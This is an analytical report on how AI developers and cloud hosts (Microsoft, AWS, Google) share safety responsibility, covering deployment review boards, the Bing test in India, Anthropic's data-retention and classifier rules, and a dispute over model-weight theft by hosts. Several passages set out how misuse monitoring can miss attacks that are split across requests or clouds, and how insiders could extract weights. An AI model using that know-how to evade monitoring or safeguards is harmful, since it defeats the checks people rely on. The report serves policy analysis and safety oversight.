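The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". That phrase is the only safety condition in either announcement. It follows the mention of post-AGI models, so it most naturally applies only to them, not to the GPT models Microsoft sells today.

It is also vague. OpenAI might be entitled to insist on its own classifiers, or Microsoft might only have to use filters it thinks suitable. The announcement leaves open who decides and what happens if the companies disagree.

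Microsoft's April announcement mentions neither guardrails nor AGI. Terms that an amendment doesn't change normally stay in force, so the condition may still apply. But the announcement is a short summary of a private contract and doesn't show whether it does.

The October agreement contained one other limit that could matter for safety. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to computing-power thresholds. OpenAI said these thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models, so they wouldn't have constrained ordinary work.

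### What OpenAI's promises are worth on Azure

If OpenAI's safety review concludes that a new model is too dangerous to release, OpenAI can keep the model off its own platform and Bedrock. Whether it can also keep the model from Microsoft depends on when Microsoft gets access, which neither announcement specifies.

The October agreement makes this less reassuring. It gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Research included models "intended for internal deployment or research only", which could include a model that OpenAI had decided to withhold. Rights to research don't necessarily include permission to sell it, though, and OpenAI didn't specify in its summary what Microsoft may do with such a model.

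The more likely problem arises when OpenAI approves a model because of particular safeguards, such as its own classifiers and investigators. On Azure, Microsoft supplies both. Microsoft's safeguards may be just as good, but OpenAI's approval would then depend on work that OpenAI doesn't do.

Microsoft could also change the model. Under the October agreement it kept its rights to OpenAI's model weights and fine-tuning code, which a company can use to train a model to refuse less often. This takes far less retraining than the amount that would trigger an assessment under Microsoft's own safety framework. OpenAI's framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed, which might not include a version altered by Microsoft. There is no sign that Microsoft has released a model weakened in this way, and its general rules on responsible AI would presumably still apply if it did.

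### The Deployment Safety Board

The joint board could have closed much of this gap. In *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them.

The companies first agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment", a phrase that would cover both OpenAI's launch and a later launch by Microsoft. Staff then prepared detailed records of how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including the results of adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. They drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. In its review, the board also looked for abilities that nobody had yet noticed.

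Microsoft said it had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4. It then separately reviewed the model inside a finished product, where it could add and test filters and other protections. For Bing's chatbot, those protections included classifiers, hidden instructions to the model and a cap on conversation length.

Microsoft's description doesn't cover who sat on the board, how many seats each company had or how the board would resolve a disagreement. Other accounts differ on whose board it was. The New York Times called it a joint effort, while two members of Congress and TechCrunch described it as OpenAI's. If the board was joint, Microsoft would have been ignoring its own procedure by going ahead despite the board's refusal, but a refusal from OpenAI's own board might have been only advice to Microsoft.

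### The India test

In February 2023, Bing's new chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have come across the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had tested the chatbot there, according to Semafor.

In a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft didn't have the joint safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching it more widely.

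Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said that the Indian tests did not use any OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record in general terms, but the article does not include OpenAI's account of the test.

Microsoft then reversed its position. In an August 2024 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote that Microsoft had denied the testing until the whistleblower's report and press scrutiny. They referred to Microsoft's "admission" that it had used an early GPT-4 before safety approval. They asked OpenAI whether it had changed its process since, and who could veto a release.

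In May 2026 a second former employee gave a similar account in Musk's lawsuit. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She thought the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, though she didn't think the model itself had posed a huge risk.

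The main fact now seems fairly certain, since Microsoft gave up its denial and Campbell's testimony agrees with Kokotajlo's account. The claim that the board knowingly let the wider launch go ahead is less certain, because it comes from Kokotajlo, who was partly repeating what others had told him. Shaw's statement that a predecessor body approved the 2023 release could also be true, since a board can miss an earlier test and still approve the launch.

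The test was small compared with a worldwide launch, but it is directly relevant to third-party clouds because a host tested a developer's unreleased model on the public before the agreed safety review. OpenAI employees apparently had to guess which model the product used.

OpenAI's own managers may not always have respected the board either. Futurism reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. That incident was separate from Microsoft's test in India.

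### Does OpenAI's review control releases on Azure today?

OpenAI still described the board as active in July 2024, when it told a group of senators that a Deployment Safety Board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold" (quoted by Warren and Trahan). The announcements of October 2025 and April 2026 don't mention the board, but they are mainly about money and intellectual property, so the omission is weak evidence that the board no longer exists.

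Besides the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's board of directors oversees major releases, as OpenAI (2025) explained before the Paris AI summit. The committee can stop a release over safety concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body*. However, its powers are over OpenAI, and Microsoft's managers don't answer to OpenAI's directors.

OpenAI's review probably controls the first release of a new model on Azure. Under the April terms, OpenAI's products "ship first on Azure", which suggests that OpenAI decides when a product is ready. Microsoft would also have little to gain from launching a model that its main AI partner had publicly called unsafe. But neither announcement gives OpenAI a veto, so this control depends on the usual order of events and Microsoft's commercial interests.

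The April terms make an exception to the Azure-first rule if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities", which probably refers to technical features. If a safeguard counted as a necessary capability, OpenAI could launch a model elsewhere first when Azure lacked it, but still couldn't make Microsoft add it.

OpenAI's review has less influence once a model is on sale, because Microsoft chooses the filters and decides which of its products will use the model. Microsoft's 2023 paper describes its product review as independent of the joint board, and the later announcements don't require OpenAI to agree to these decisions.

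### Two checks or divided responsibility

Microsoft argues that two reviews catch more problems than one. OpenAI knows the model and can test it during training, while Microsoft knows the product and its customers. Microsoft told the UK government that its practices "build upon and complement" OpenAI's, and that readers should read the two companies' answers together.

Having two companies review a model makes its release safer only if either company can block it. Suppose each company's review would miss a serious danger one time in five, and that the two reviews fail independently. If both companies must approve a release, the danger gets through 4% of the time. If either can release the model on its own, the danger gets through 36% of the time, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. The joint board was meant to require both companies' approval, but in India Microsoft acted as though its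 own was enough.

OpenAI's review tests mainly for dangerous abilities, while Microsoft's checks whether the product's protections work. Microsoft may catch a faulty filter that OpenAI would never see, but its review doesn't provide a second opinion on whether the model is too dangerous to sell.

The opposing view is that each company can blame the other. If someone used a GPT model on Azure to plan an attack, OpenAI could say that Microsoft ran the model and chose the filters. Microsoft could reply that OpenAI had judged the model safe enough to release. Microsoft ran the India test, but blame fell partly on OpenAI. TechCrunch listed the test among the warning signs that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to briefly remove Altman in 2023. None of the accounts of the test mentions any consequence for Microsoft.

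California law holds OpenAI to its published framework even for models it supplies to Microsoft, and Microsoft has its own duties to its customers. For a routine release that both companies support, two reviews are probably better than one. The arrangement is weaker when OpenAI wants to wait and Microsoft doesn't, or when OpenAI's approval assumes a safeguard that Microsoft hasn't installed. The companies could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing the term of their agreement that covers whether Microsoft may release a model on Azure without approval from OpenAI's safety review.

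## Safeguards that developers require on every cloud

In June 2026 Anthropic attached new conditions to its strongest models on every cloud that sells them. Customers of AWS, Google and Microsoft could use the models only if they agreed to have their prompts and the models' answers stored for 30 days. AWS had to change how Bedrock worked to comply, which is stronger evidence than a clause in a framework that a developer can impose safeguards on another company's cloud. But many customers objected, and within three months Anthropic had given up receiving their data from Bedrock.

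### The Covered Model rules

Anthropic calls a model a Covered Model when its abilities are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and would make misuse more dangerous. By December, Anthropic had designated six Covered Models: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and their restricted counterparts, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 isn't a Covered Model, so the extra rules don't apply to its customers on any cloud. AWS also treats Fable 5.1 as a Covered Model in its government cloud regions.

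Anthropic's main rule for Covered Models requires the company holding customers' prompts and answers to keep them for at least 30 days, then delete them unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them longer. Automated systems check the stored data for harmful content. Companies with sensitive data often arrange zero data retention, under which nobody stores their prompts and answers after processing. Anthropic ended that option for Covered Models, apart from a later exemption.

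Customers can keep zero retention for other Claude models, but they may have to separate them from the Covered Models. In Foundry, this takes a second Azure subscription, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. On Bedrock, the customer changes a setting, and even then no data is stored for models that don't require it, such as Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, or split a spying operation into tasks that each look harmless. A system that checks each request and then deletes it can't connect them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, reported by Anthropic in September, that used an AI agent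 to hand attack tasks to other agents and keep stolen credentials between sessions.

Anthropic was already considering the change ten weeks before the rule took effect. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it finished an internal report on 29 March about how different retention policies could improve its safeguards.

### Classifiers that switch models

Fable 5 also came with classifiers that checked incoming requests. If they flagged a prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health as harmful, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead. AWS announced this for Bedrock at the launch on 9 June and said customers would pay the Opus rate for rerouted prompts. If a block came partway through a conversation, they would pay the Fable rate up to that point and the Opus rate afterwards. AWS's technical documentation, *Claude Fable 5*, also sets charges for outright refusals,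 so Opus 4.8 may not answer every blocked request.

The billing rules are modest evidence that classifiers run on Bedrock, since AWS would otherwise have little reason to set prices for blocked requests. The rules don't show whether the classifiers are the same version that Anthropic uses on its own platform, or how well they work on Bedrock.

AWS's AI Red Team also worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's safeguards, according to AWS's chief information security officer, Amy Herzog. She mentioned the work in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, written as the model returned to Bedrock after a suspension in June. Amazon's own safety framework didn't require this work.

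### Restricted access to Mythos

Anthropic can't rely on Fable's classifiers for Mythos, so it restricts who can use the model. In June AWS offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of customers who already had access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. The intended uses included finding software vulnerabilities, designing drugs and screening for biological threats. Anthropic tells anyone who wants a restricted model to contact its own account team, which suggests it has at least some say in who gets access through a cloud.

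Limiting the model to approved accounts is probably the easiest safeguard to extend to a host. AWS only has to block unapproved accounts, and nobody has to read or move customers' prompts. The restriction is less useful if someone steals an approved customer's credentials, which is one reason to store Mythos traffic as well.

### Why customers objected

To use Fable 5 on Bedrock in June, a customer had to turn on the "provider_data_share" setting, which allowed AWS to keep the customer's prompts and the model's answers and share them with Anthropic. Anthropic required human review of this data as well as storage. AWS warned in its launch post that customers' data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

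InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that the model would not work without data sharing. With every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed inside AWS and the developer never saw it, which was why many companies had approved Bedrock. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that without this guarantee Bedrock was just "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

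The change also created legal work for regulated companies, which would have to add Anthropic to the list of firms that handle their data and amend their data-protection agreements. A healthcare company might have the contract it needed to share patient data with AWS but not with Anthropic. Farris also worried that American legal requests would be able to reach European companies' data. AWS is also an American company, so this may have been less of a change than it seemed.

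InfoQ reported that security teams had no advance notice. They could block data sharing across a whole organisation, but AWS had put the instructions in a subsection of its documentation and hadn't announced them.

Many regulated companies accepted that a person should check suspicious activity, but wanted one of their own employees to do it. Strict rules often govern who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, and these companies already have staff who are allowed to see them. Anthropic could therefore address much of their objection without giving up monitoring.

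### From Anthropic to AWS to the customer

By 1 September, when Fable 5.1 went on sale, AWS had replaced the sharing requirement with review by its own staff. The new setting, "aws_review", keeps the data inside AWS. The old setting still works for customers who had turned it on, but AWS no longer uses it to share data. The Google-managed version of Claude similarly keeps stored data in Google Cloud.

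AWS enforces the rule automatically. If a customer has chosen zero retention and hasn't received an exemption, Bedrock returns an error instead of running a Covered Model. AWS also says that some developers require "Amazon to conduct human review as a condition of access to their models", which is rare public evidence of what a developer can demand from a host.

The review's effect is harder to judge. AWS writes that it "may" review the data, but it doesn't state on its retention page how often it does so or what it tells Anthropic. Anthropic requires the data to be stored for at least 30 days, while AWS promises to keep it for up to 30 days. Both probably mean 30 days, but AWS could delete data after ten days without contradicting its page.

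On 1 September, Anthropic announced a further change, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets eligible customers store the data in their own cloud accounts with their own encryption keys. Automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

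According to Pogorelec, staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the conversations, and the alerts contain no prompts or answers. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company also runs the monitoring. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

The weakness is that an alert may go to the person responsible for the misuse. A bank whose login has been stolen has good reason to investigate, but a small company set up to run cyberattacks would ignore the alert. Anthropic and the clouds therefore have to screen out such companies when deciding who is eligible.

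### The temporary exemption and the position in December

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable models with zero data retention. The exemption covers customers' internal business applications, though some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their eligible business customers. On AWS, it lasts until 31 December 2026 for Fable 5 and 5.1, according to the AWS launch article reposted by HKU SPACE. Anthropic has since added Fable 5.2 to the exemption, but not Mythos.

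Anthropic kept some control over exemptions on Bedrock. In documentation that predates Fable 5.2, AWS told customers that eligibility "is managed by Anthropic". Customers now apply through AWS, which assesses each account and model "in coordination with the model provider".

The exemption is in tension with Anthropic's reason for the rule. Classifiers still check each request from an exempt customer, but nobody stores the requests to look for patterns across them. In its announcement of EFS, Anthropic mentions misuse through stolen enterprise credentials, which could happen even at a well-run bank. Anthropic presumably decided to accept this risk for a few months with customers it trusted.

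Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. It wasn't yet available in Foundry, where support was "coming soon".

| Route | Who stores Covered Model data by default | Who runs the monitoring under EFS | EFS in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, directly or on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Public beta |
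| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Public beta |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Public beta |
| Claude in Foundry | Probably Anthropic, which runs the service | Not yet available | "Coming soon" |

Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's Bedrock login and uses Fable for a week to look for flaws in other companies' software, making forty harmless-looking requests a day. Under the June rule, Anthropic would have received all 280 requests and could have compared them with activity on its own platform. If AWS does the review, it has the same records but can't see what the thief does on Anthropic's platform or Google Cloud. If the bank is exempt, its requests leave no stored record for safety monitoring. Under EFS, the monitoring can alert the bank, but it's unclear whether it can connect the thief to a login stolen from another bank.

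Customers' privacy has improved since June, but Anthropic can no longer compare Bedrock traffic with its own. This matters most for detecting attackers who spread their work across several clouds.

### OpenAI's rules on Bedrock and its own platform

OpenAI has also required AWS to store data on Bedrock, but much less of it. For the GPT-5.6 models, AWS stores only the traffic that classifiers flag, and keeps it for up to 30 days. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available* says the model's developer requires this. Automated systems check the stored traffic, and AWS says its security design prevents its operators from reading customers' prompts.

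AWS doesn't share the flagged data with OpenAI unless the customer opts in, according to AWS's *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna on Amazon Bedrock*. But according to AWS's general retention page, Bedrock doesn't currently support sharing data with any developer, so opting in would have no effect if that page is up to date.

Storing only flagged traffic should catch someone who tries hundreds of versions of a forbidden question, since many of the attempts would probably trigger a classifier. It is less useful against an attacker whose requests all look innocent, and Anthropic cites such attacks as a reason to store all traffic. OpenAI's approach exposes less customer data but depends more on classifiers detecting misuse in a single exchange.

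On 19 August OpenAI previewed another approach, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. With OpenAI's system, customers keep the data on infrastructure they control, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the data on its own machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

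OpenAI's design is close to EFS but differs in who learns about a problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives an alert's category and severity, but not the conversation, and can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. Anthropic's announcement of EFS describes alerts to customers but no equivalent signal to Anthropic. OpenAI's system therefore seems better suited to cases where the customer is the attacker.

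OpenAI's promise of zero retention also has exceptions. In its documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. OpenAI may then keep encrypted records that its staff don't read. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

OpenAI described Private Safety Processing as a service for its API customers and didn't mention Bedrock or Azure. Microsoft doesn't make prompts on Azure available to OpenAI, so Microsoft would probably have to run any similar system there itself. Anthropic included all three clouds in its plans for EFS from the start.

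### How far commercial pressure changed the rules

Anthropic acknowledges that customers influenced the revision. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes its reference to "feedback we've received from customers on price, data retention, and safeguards". The company also says that it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, and that its discussions included every American bank that regulators class as globally important.

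Competition from OpenAI probably influenced the timing of EFS more than its design. Anthropic announced EFS 13 days after OpenAI's preview, which Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called a "competitive wedge" against Anthropic. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial industry security group had already spent months working with Anthropic on the problem. They wanted to settle who would hold the data and the encryption keys, and when a person could look at a conversation.

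AWS had its own reason to want a change, since Bedrock appealed to customers partly because it kept data away from developers. There is no public record of what AWS asked Anthropic for, so any claim about its influence is a guess.

The pressure mostly changed who stores the data and who can read it. Anthropic kept the classifiers, the limits on Mythos and the principle that someone should monitor Covered Models across many requests. The temporary exemption was the largest safety concession because it suspended that monitoring for some customers.

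### What a developer can make a host do

AWS accepted a requirement that angered some of its customers and undercut one of Bedrock's main selling points, most likely because Anthropic could otherwise have kept Fable 5 off Bedrock. OpenAI may have similar leverage, which would explain why AWS stores flagged GPT traffic at OpenAI's request.

Anthropic imposed the Covered Model rules when it launched new models, and left its older models under their existing terms. A host that wants a new model has a strong reason to accept conditions, but it might resist if a developer tried to add them to a model that thousands of its customers already used. The Covered Model rules provide no evidence of how hosts would respond in that case.

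A host can also meet a requirement formally but do the work poorly. A Covered Model won't run on Bedrock without the right setting, which gives customers fairly good evidence that AWS enforces the storage rule. But customers can't see how carefully AWS reviews what it stores, and Anthropic can't check this from the conversations because it no longer receives them.

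## The dispute over model weights stored in partners' data centres

A host that runs Claude on its own machines holds a copy of the model's weights. Anyone who stole that copy could run Claude without classifiers, monitoring or a usage policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, posted *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* there in November 2025. He argued that Anthropic couldn't stop Amazon, Google or Microsoft from taking the weights if their executives chose to, and so was probably in breach of its RSP. Two Anthropic employees replied to the post, and much of the disagreement was over whether a cloud company's staff count as "insiders".

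### What version 2.2 promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force at the time. Under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy listed the attackers it meant:

| Attacker | Covered by the standard? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist groups | Yes |
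| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| Internal employees | Yes, except "sophisticated" insiders and those working for a state |
| State-sponsored programmes | Only if they use broad, untargeted techniques |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build novel attacks on unknown flaws | No |

Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders out of scope. The exception is in a footnote to the words "internal employees". A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights", while a sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems.

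Anthropic widened that exception on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first released a model under ASL-3. The footnote had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a "minor revision", but its defence against Habryka depended on the wider exception. In the changelog, Anthropic reasoned that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to jailbreak a model than to steal one. It added that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" didn't affect the risk much.

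### Habryka's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
2. Amazon and Google hold Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres. Habryka inferred this from the number of regions where they sold Claude. He assumed the same of Microsoft, whose partnership with Anthropic was announced on the day he posted.
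3. A senior executive could give an espionage team physical access to the machines, for instance by having someone alter the access logs or send a new copy of the model to a different machine. Anthropic probably had no cameras in the buildings and no logs that it could be sure were genuine.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a machine. Anthropic had itself published a paper on what it would take to make this nearly impossible, and most of those measures weren't standard in data centres.
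5. Anthropic was therefore not protected against a group that it had promised to be protected against.

The second step is well supported for Amazon, because AWS runs Claude on Bedrock and needs the weights to do so. It is less well supported for Microsoft. Foundry at first sold only a version of Claude that ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, so the launch didn't by itself show that Microsoft held the weights. Habryka argued in a postscript that Microsoft's data centres had a worse reputation for security and that outside hackers might get in without any executive's help, though he said he was "really not confident" of this.

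Habryka had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument one or two months earlier. His concern was whether the RSP's promises meant anything. He didn't think the arrangement was especially reckless, and wasn't even sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

### How likely was a theft?

Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of the theft, and about 6% likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

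Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told Habryka on Twitter that even this was far too high. He argued that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and that Microsoft would lose more from getting caught than it could gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had committed fraud over its cars' emissions with less to gain. He described a hypothetical case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude made Microsoft 10% more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was below 10%.

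If the 10% gain means ten percentage points, the theft would add 3% to Microsoft's expected value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, it would pay only if exposure cost the company less than 30% of its value. Hodak could well be right that the real harm would be greater, especially to executives who might go to prison.

But Anthropic's policy listed kinds of attacker whether or not they were likely to try, so the low probability doesn't show that the company kept its promise. The standard covers terrorist groups, for example, though presumably few of them are planning to steal Claude's weights.

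### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered, "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments," and said clouds were no different. He said Anthropic had made no exceptions and that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the cloud companies could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May change to the footnote addressed the concern, and added comments off the record. Clinton's public statement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic can apply the same standard on every cloud and still have no protection against an attacker that the standard leaves out.

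Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the May change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy's scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. His concern at this level of capability was individuals or small groups of terrorists, and he thought the theft would add little to that danger.

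This is a good reason to worry less about Amazon, which would want Claude's weights for commercial purposes, but it doesn't settle what the policy promised. Habryka agreed that Anthropic could reasonably decide not to defend against its biggest American competitors, as long as it made that clear.

### Are a host's staff insiders?

Karnofsky's best evidence is the footnote's wording, which classifies insiders by what they can access and doesn't mention who employs them. He also cited a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported a broader meaning of "insider". A report on securing model weights that the RSP recommends as guidance gave him less support. Its phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)" implies that other people can be insiders, but Karnofsky found that almost every other passage on insider threats mentioned only employees.

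However, an ordinary reader of the rest of the policy would probably conclude that an insider is someone who works for Anthropic, perhaps including contractors. The footnote explains the words "internal employees", and the changelog justifies the exclusion by referring to employees. The policy covers outside companies elsewhere, in its rules on suppliers and in the criterion on third-party environments.

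The policy also doesn't resolve an overlap between its categories of attacker. An Amazon engineer with access to the machines who joined a corporate espionage team would be part of a group that is in scope, but she might also be a sophisticated insider, who is out of scope.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive had the authority to decide what an unintentionally ambiguous passage meant, and the company aimed to clarify the passage in the next update. Karnofsky's interpretation could therefore become the official one, but nobody outside the company would have known that before the argument on LessWrong.

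Karnofsky relied on the footnote, but Anthropic might have had a better defence in the exclusion for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are certainly rich enough to qualify, and the exclusion was meant for groups that Claude wouldn't make much more dangerous. Habryka had considered this defence and rejected it, arguing that the theft wouldn't require novel attacks on unknown flaws, and that if Amazon and Google counted, far more than ten organisations would.

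### How many people are out of scope

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and others who had read the policy expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky objected that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had *authorised* access to the weights. He also said that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who met the definition.

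The footnote, however, refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is much broader. A technician who services a server has access to such a system without having permission to read anything on it. When Habryka pointed this out, Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around but still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way.

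| Who is a "sophisticated insider"? | Number of people | Must Anthropic protect the weights from a host's technicians? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own people with access to the systems (Habryka) | About 50 to 100 | Yes |
| Anyone with access to the systems, including a host's staff | About 2,000 to 3,000, by Habryka's estimate | No |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky, as clarified) | Mostly Anthropic's staff | Yes, unless they have authorised access |

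Karnofsky's clarification narrowed the exclusion, so Anthropic had to show more. If a host's technicians are in scope, Anthropic has to be highly protected against them. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic met this standard, but he said that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to meet it. By this point they were arguing more about the security of data centres than about the word "insider".

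The number of insiders also affects the risk from ordinary criminals because, as another commenter pointed out, hackers typically break in by taking over an insider's account. If thousands of insiders are out of scope, a criminal gang that is in scope can try to take over any of their accounts.

Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would prefer his reading. Karnofsky said he still wasn't convinced that his own reading was the unusual one, though he wasn't confident either.

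### How hosts protect the weights

A commenter in the thread defended the hosts, arguing that entering a data centre doesn't give anyone access to the data on its servers, and took AWS as an example. AWS's servers use its Nitro System, custom hardware and software that gives no AWS employee, however senior, a way to reach customers' data. No administrator's account can override it. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims".

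Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware had a long record of breaking into it. He thought a mildly sophisticated team could get unencrypted weights from a typical rack while it was running Claude.

The two were partly talking about different attackers. The commenter described systems built to resist individual operators, while Habryka was worried about a company acting on an executive's orders. AWS controls Nitro's design, so its leadership could in principle order a weakened version. Quite a few engineers would have to keep quiet about it, and the difficulty of arranging that is probably a better protection than any chip.

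AWS has since made similar claims about Mantle, the engine that runs models on Bedrock. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says the company designed Mantle to eliminate "any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says all Bedrock models now run on Mantle, so Claude does too.

Those claims are about customers' data, which doesn't include Claude's weights. A design that keeps staff away from prompts may well keep them away from the weights on the same machine, but AWS would still need a way to load, update and delete the weights. AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in 2026 that Mantle had launched with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" (AWS), but she didn't explain how the protection works.

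The same design limits what Anthropic can check. AWS says model providers can't enter the account where Bedrock runs their models, so Anthropic can't log in to see who has accessed its weights. It has to rely on AWS's assurances or on whatever audits its contract allows.

### What Anthropic wrote in 2026

Karnofsky had said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the passage. Three months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) kept corporate espionage in scope and sophisticated insiders out of scope. It repeated the wording that Karnofsky had been unable to explain, defining sophisticated insiders as "insiders" with access to systems that process the weights, without defining "insider".

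The report lists ten notable controls on weights. For example, two employees must approve access, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Copying two terabytes at 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, which would give a monitoring team time to notice.

Most of these controls seem to cover Anthropic's own staff, devices and cloud accounts. One allows only approved "Anthropic-managed devices" to log in to systems that contain weights, which is unlikely to be true of Amazon's Bedrock. Limits on data transfer are less useful against a host that controls the network, or against a thief who carries out a disk. Anthropic says its threat modelling covers physical attacks, but none of the ten controls is about the physical security of a data centre. The same report says customers could use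 Claude Opus 4.6, a model that required ASL-3 protection, through Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Azure.

By then, version 3.0 of the policy, also from February, had replaced version 2.2 for all of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no list of attackers, and its plan to maintain the ASL-3 protections mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls". The promise that Habryka accused Anthropic of breaking now appears mainly as a description in a Risk Report.

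Version 3.4 also includes an industry-wide recommendation relevant to hosts. Anthropic thinks developers will need much stronger security once AI can automate AI research, but that companies bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google, as both a host and a rival, would be an obvious candidate for that exemption, but no such regime exists yet.

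In a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August, also has an appendix on weight security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, concern about cyberattacks drove changes to that appendix, although the Risk Report has no separate chapter or risk rating for offensive hacking.

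### What outsiders cannot verify

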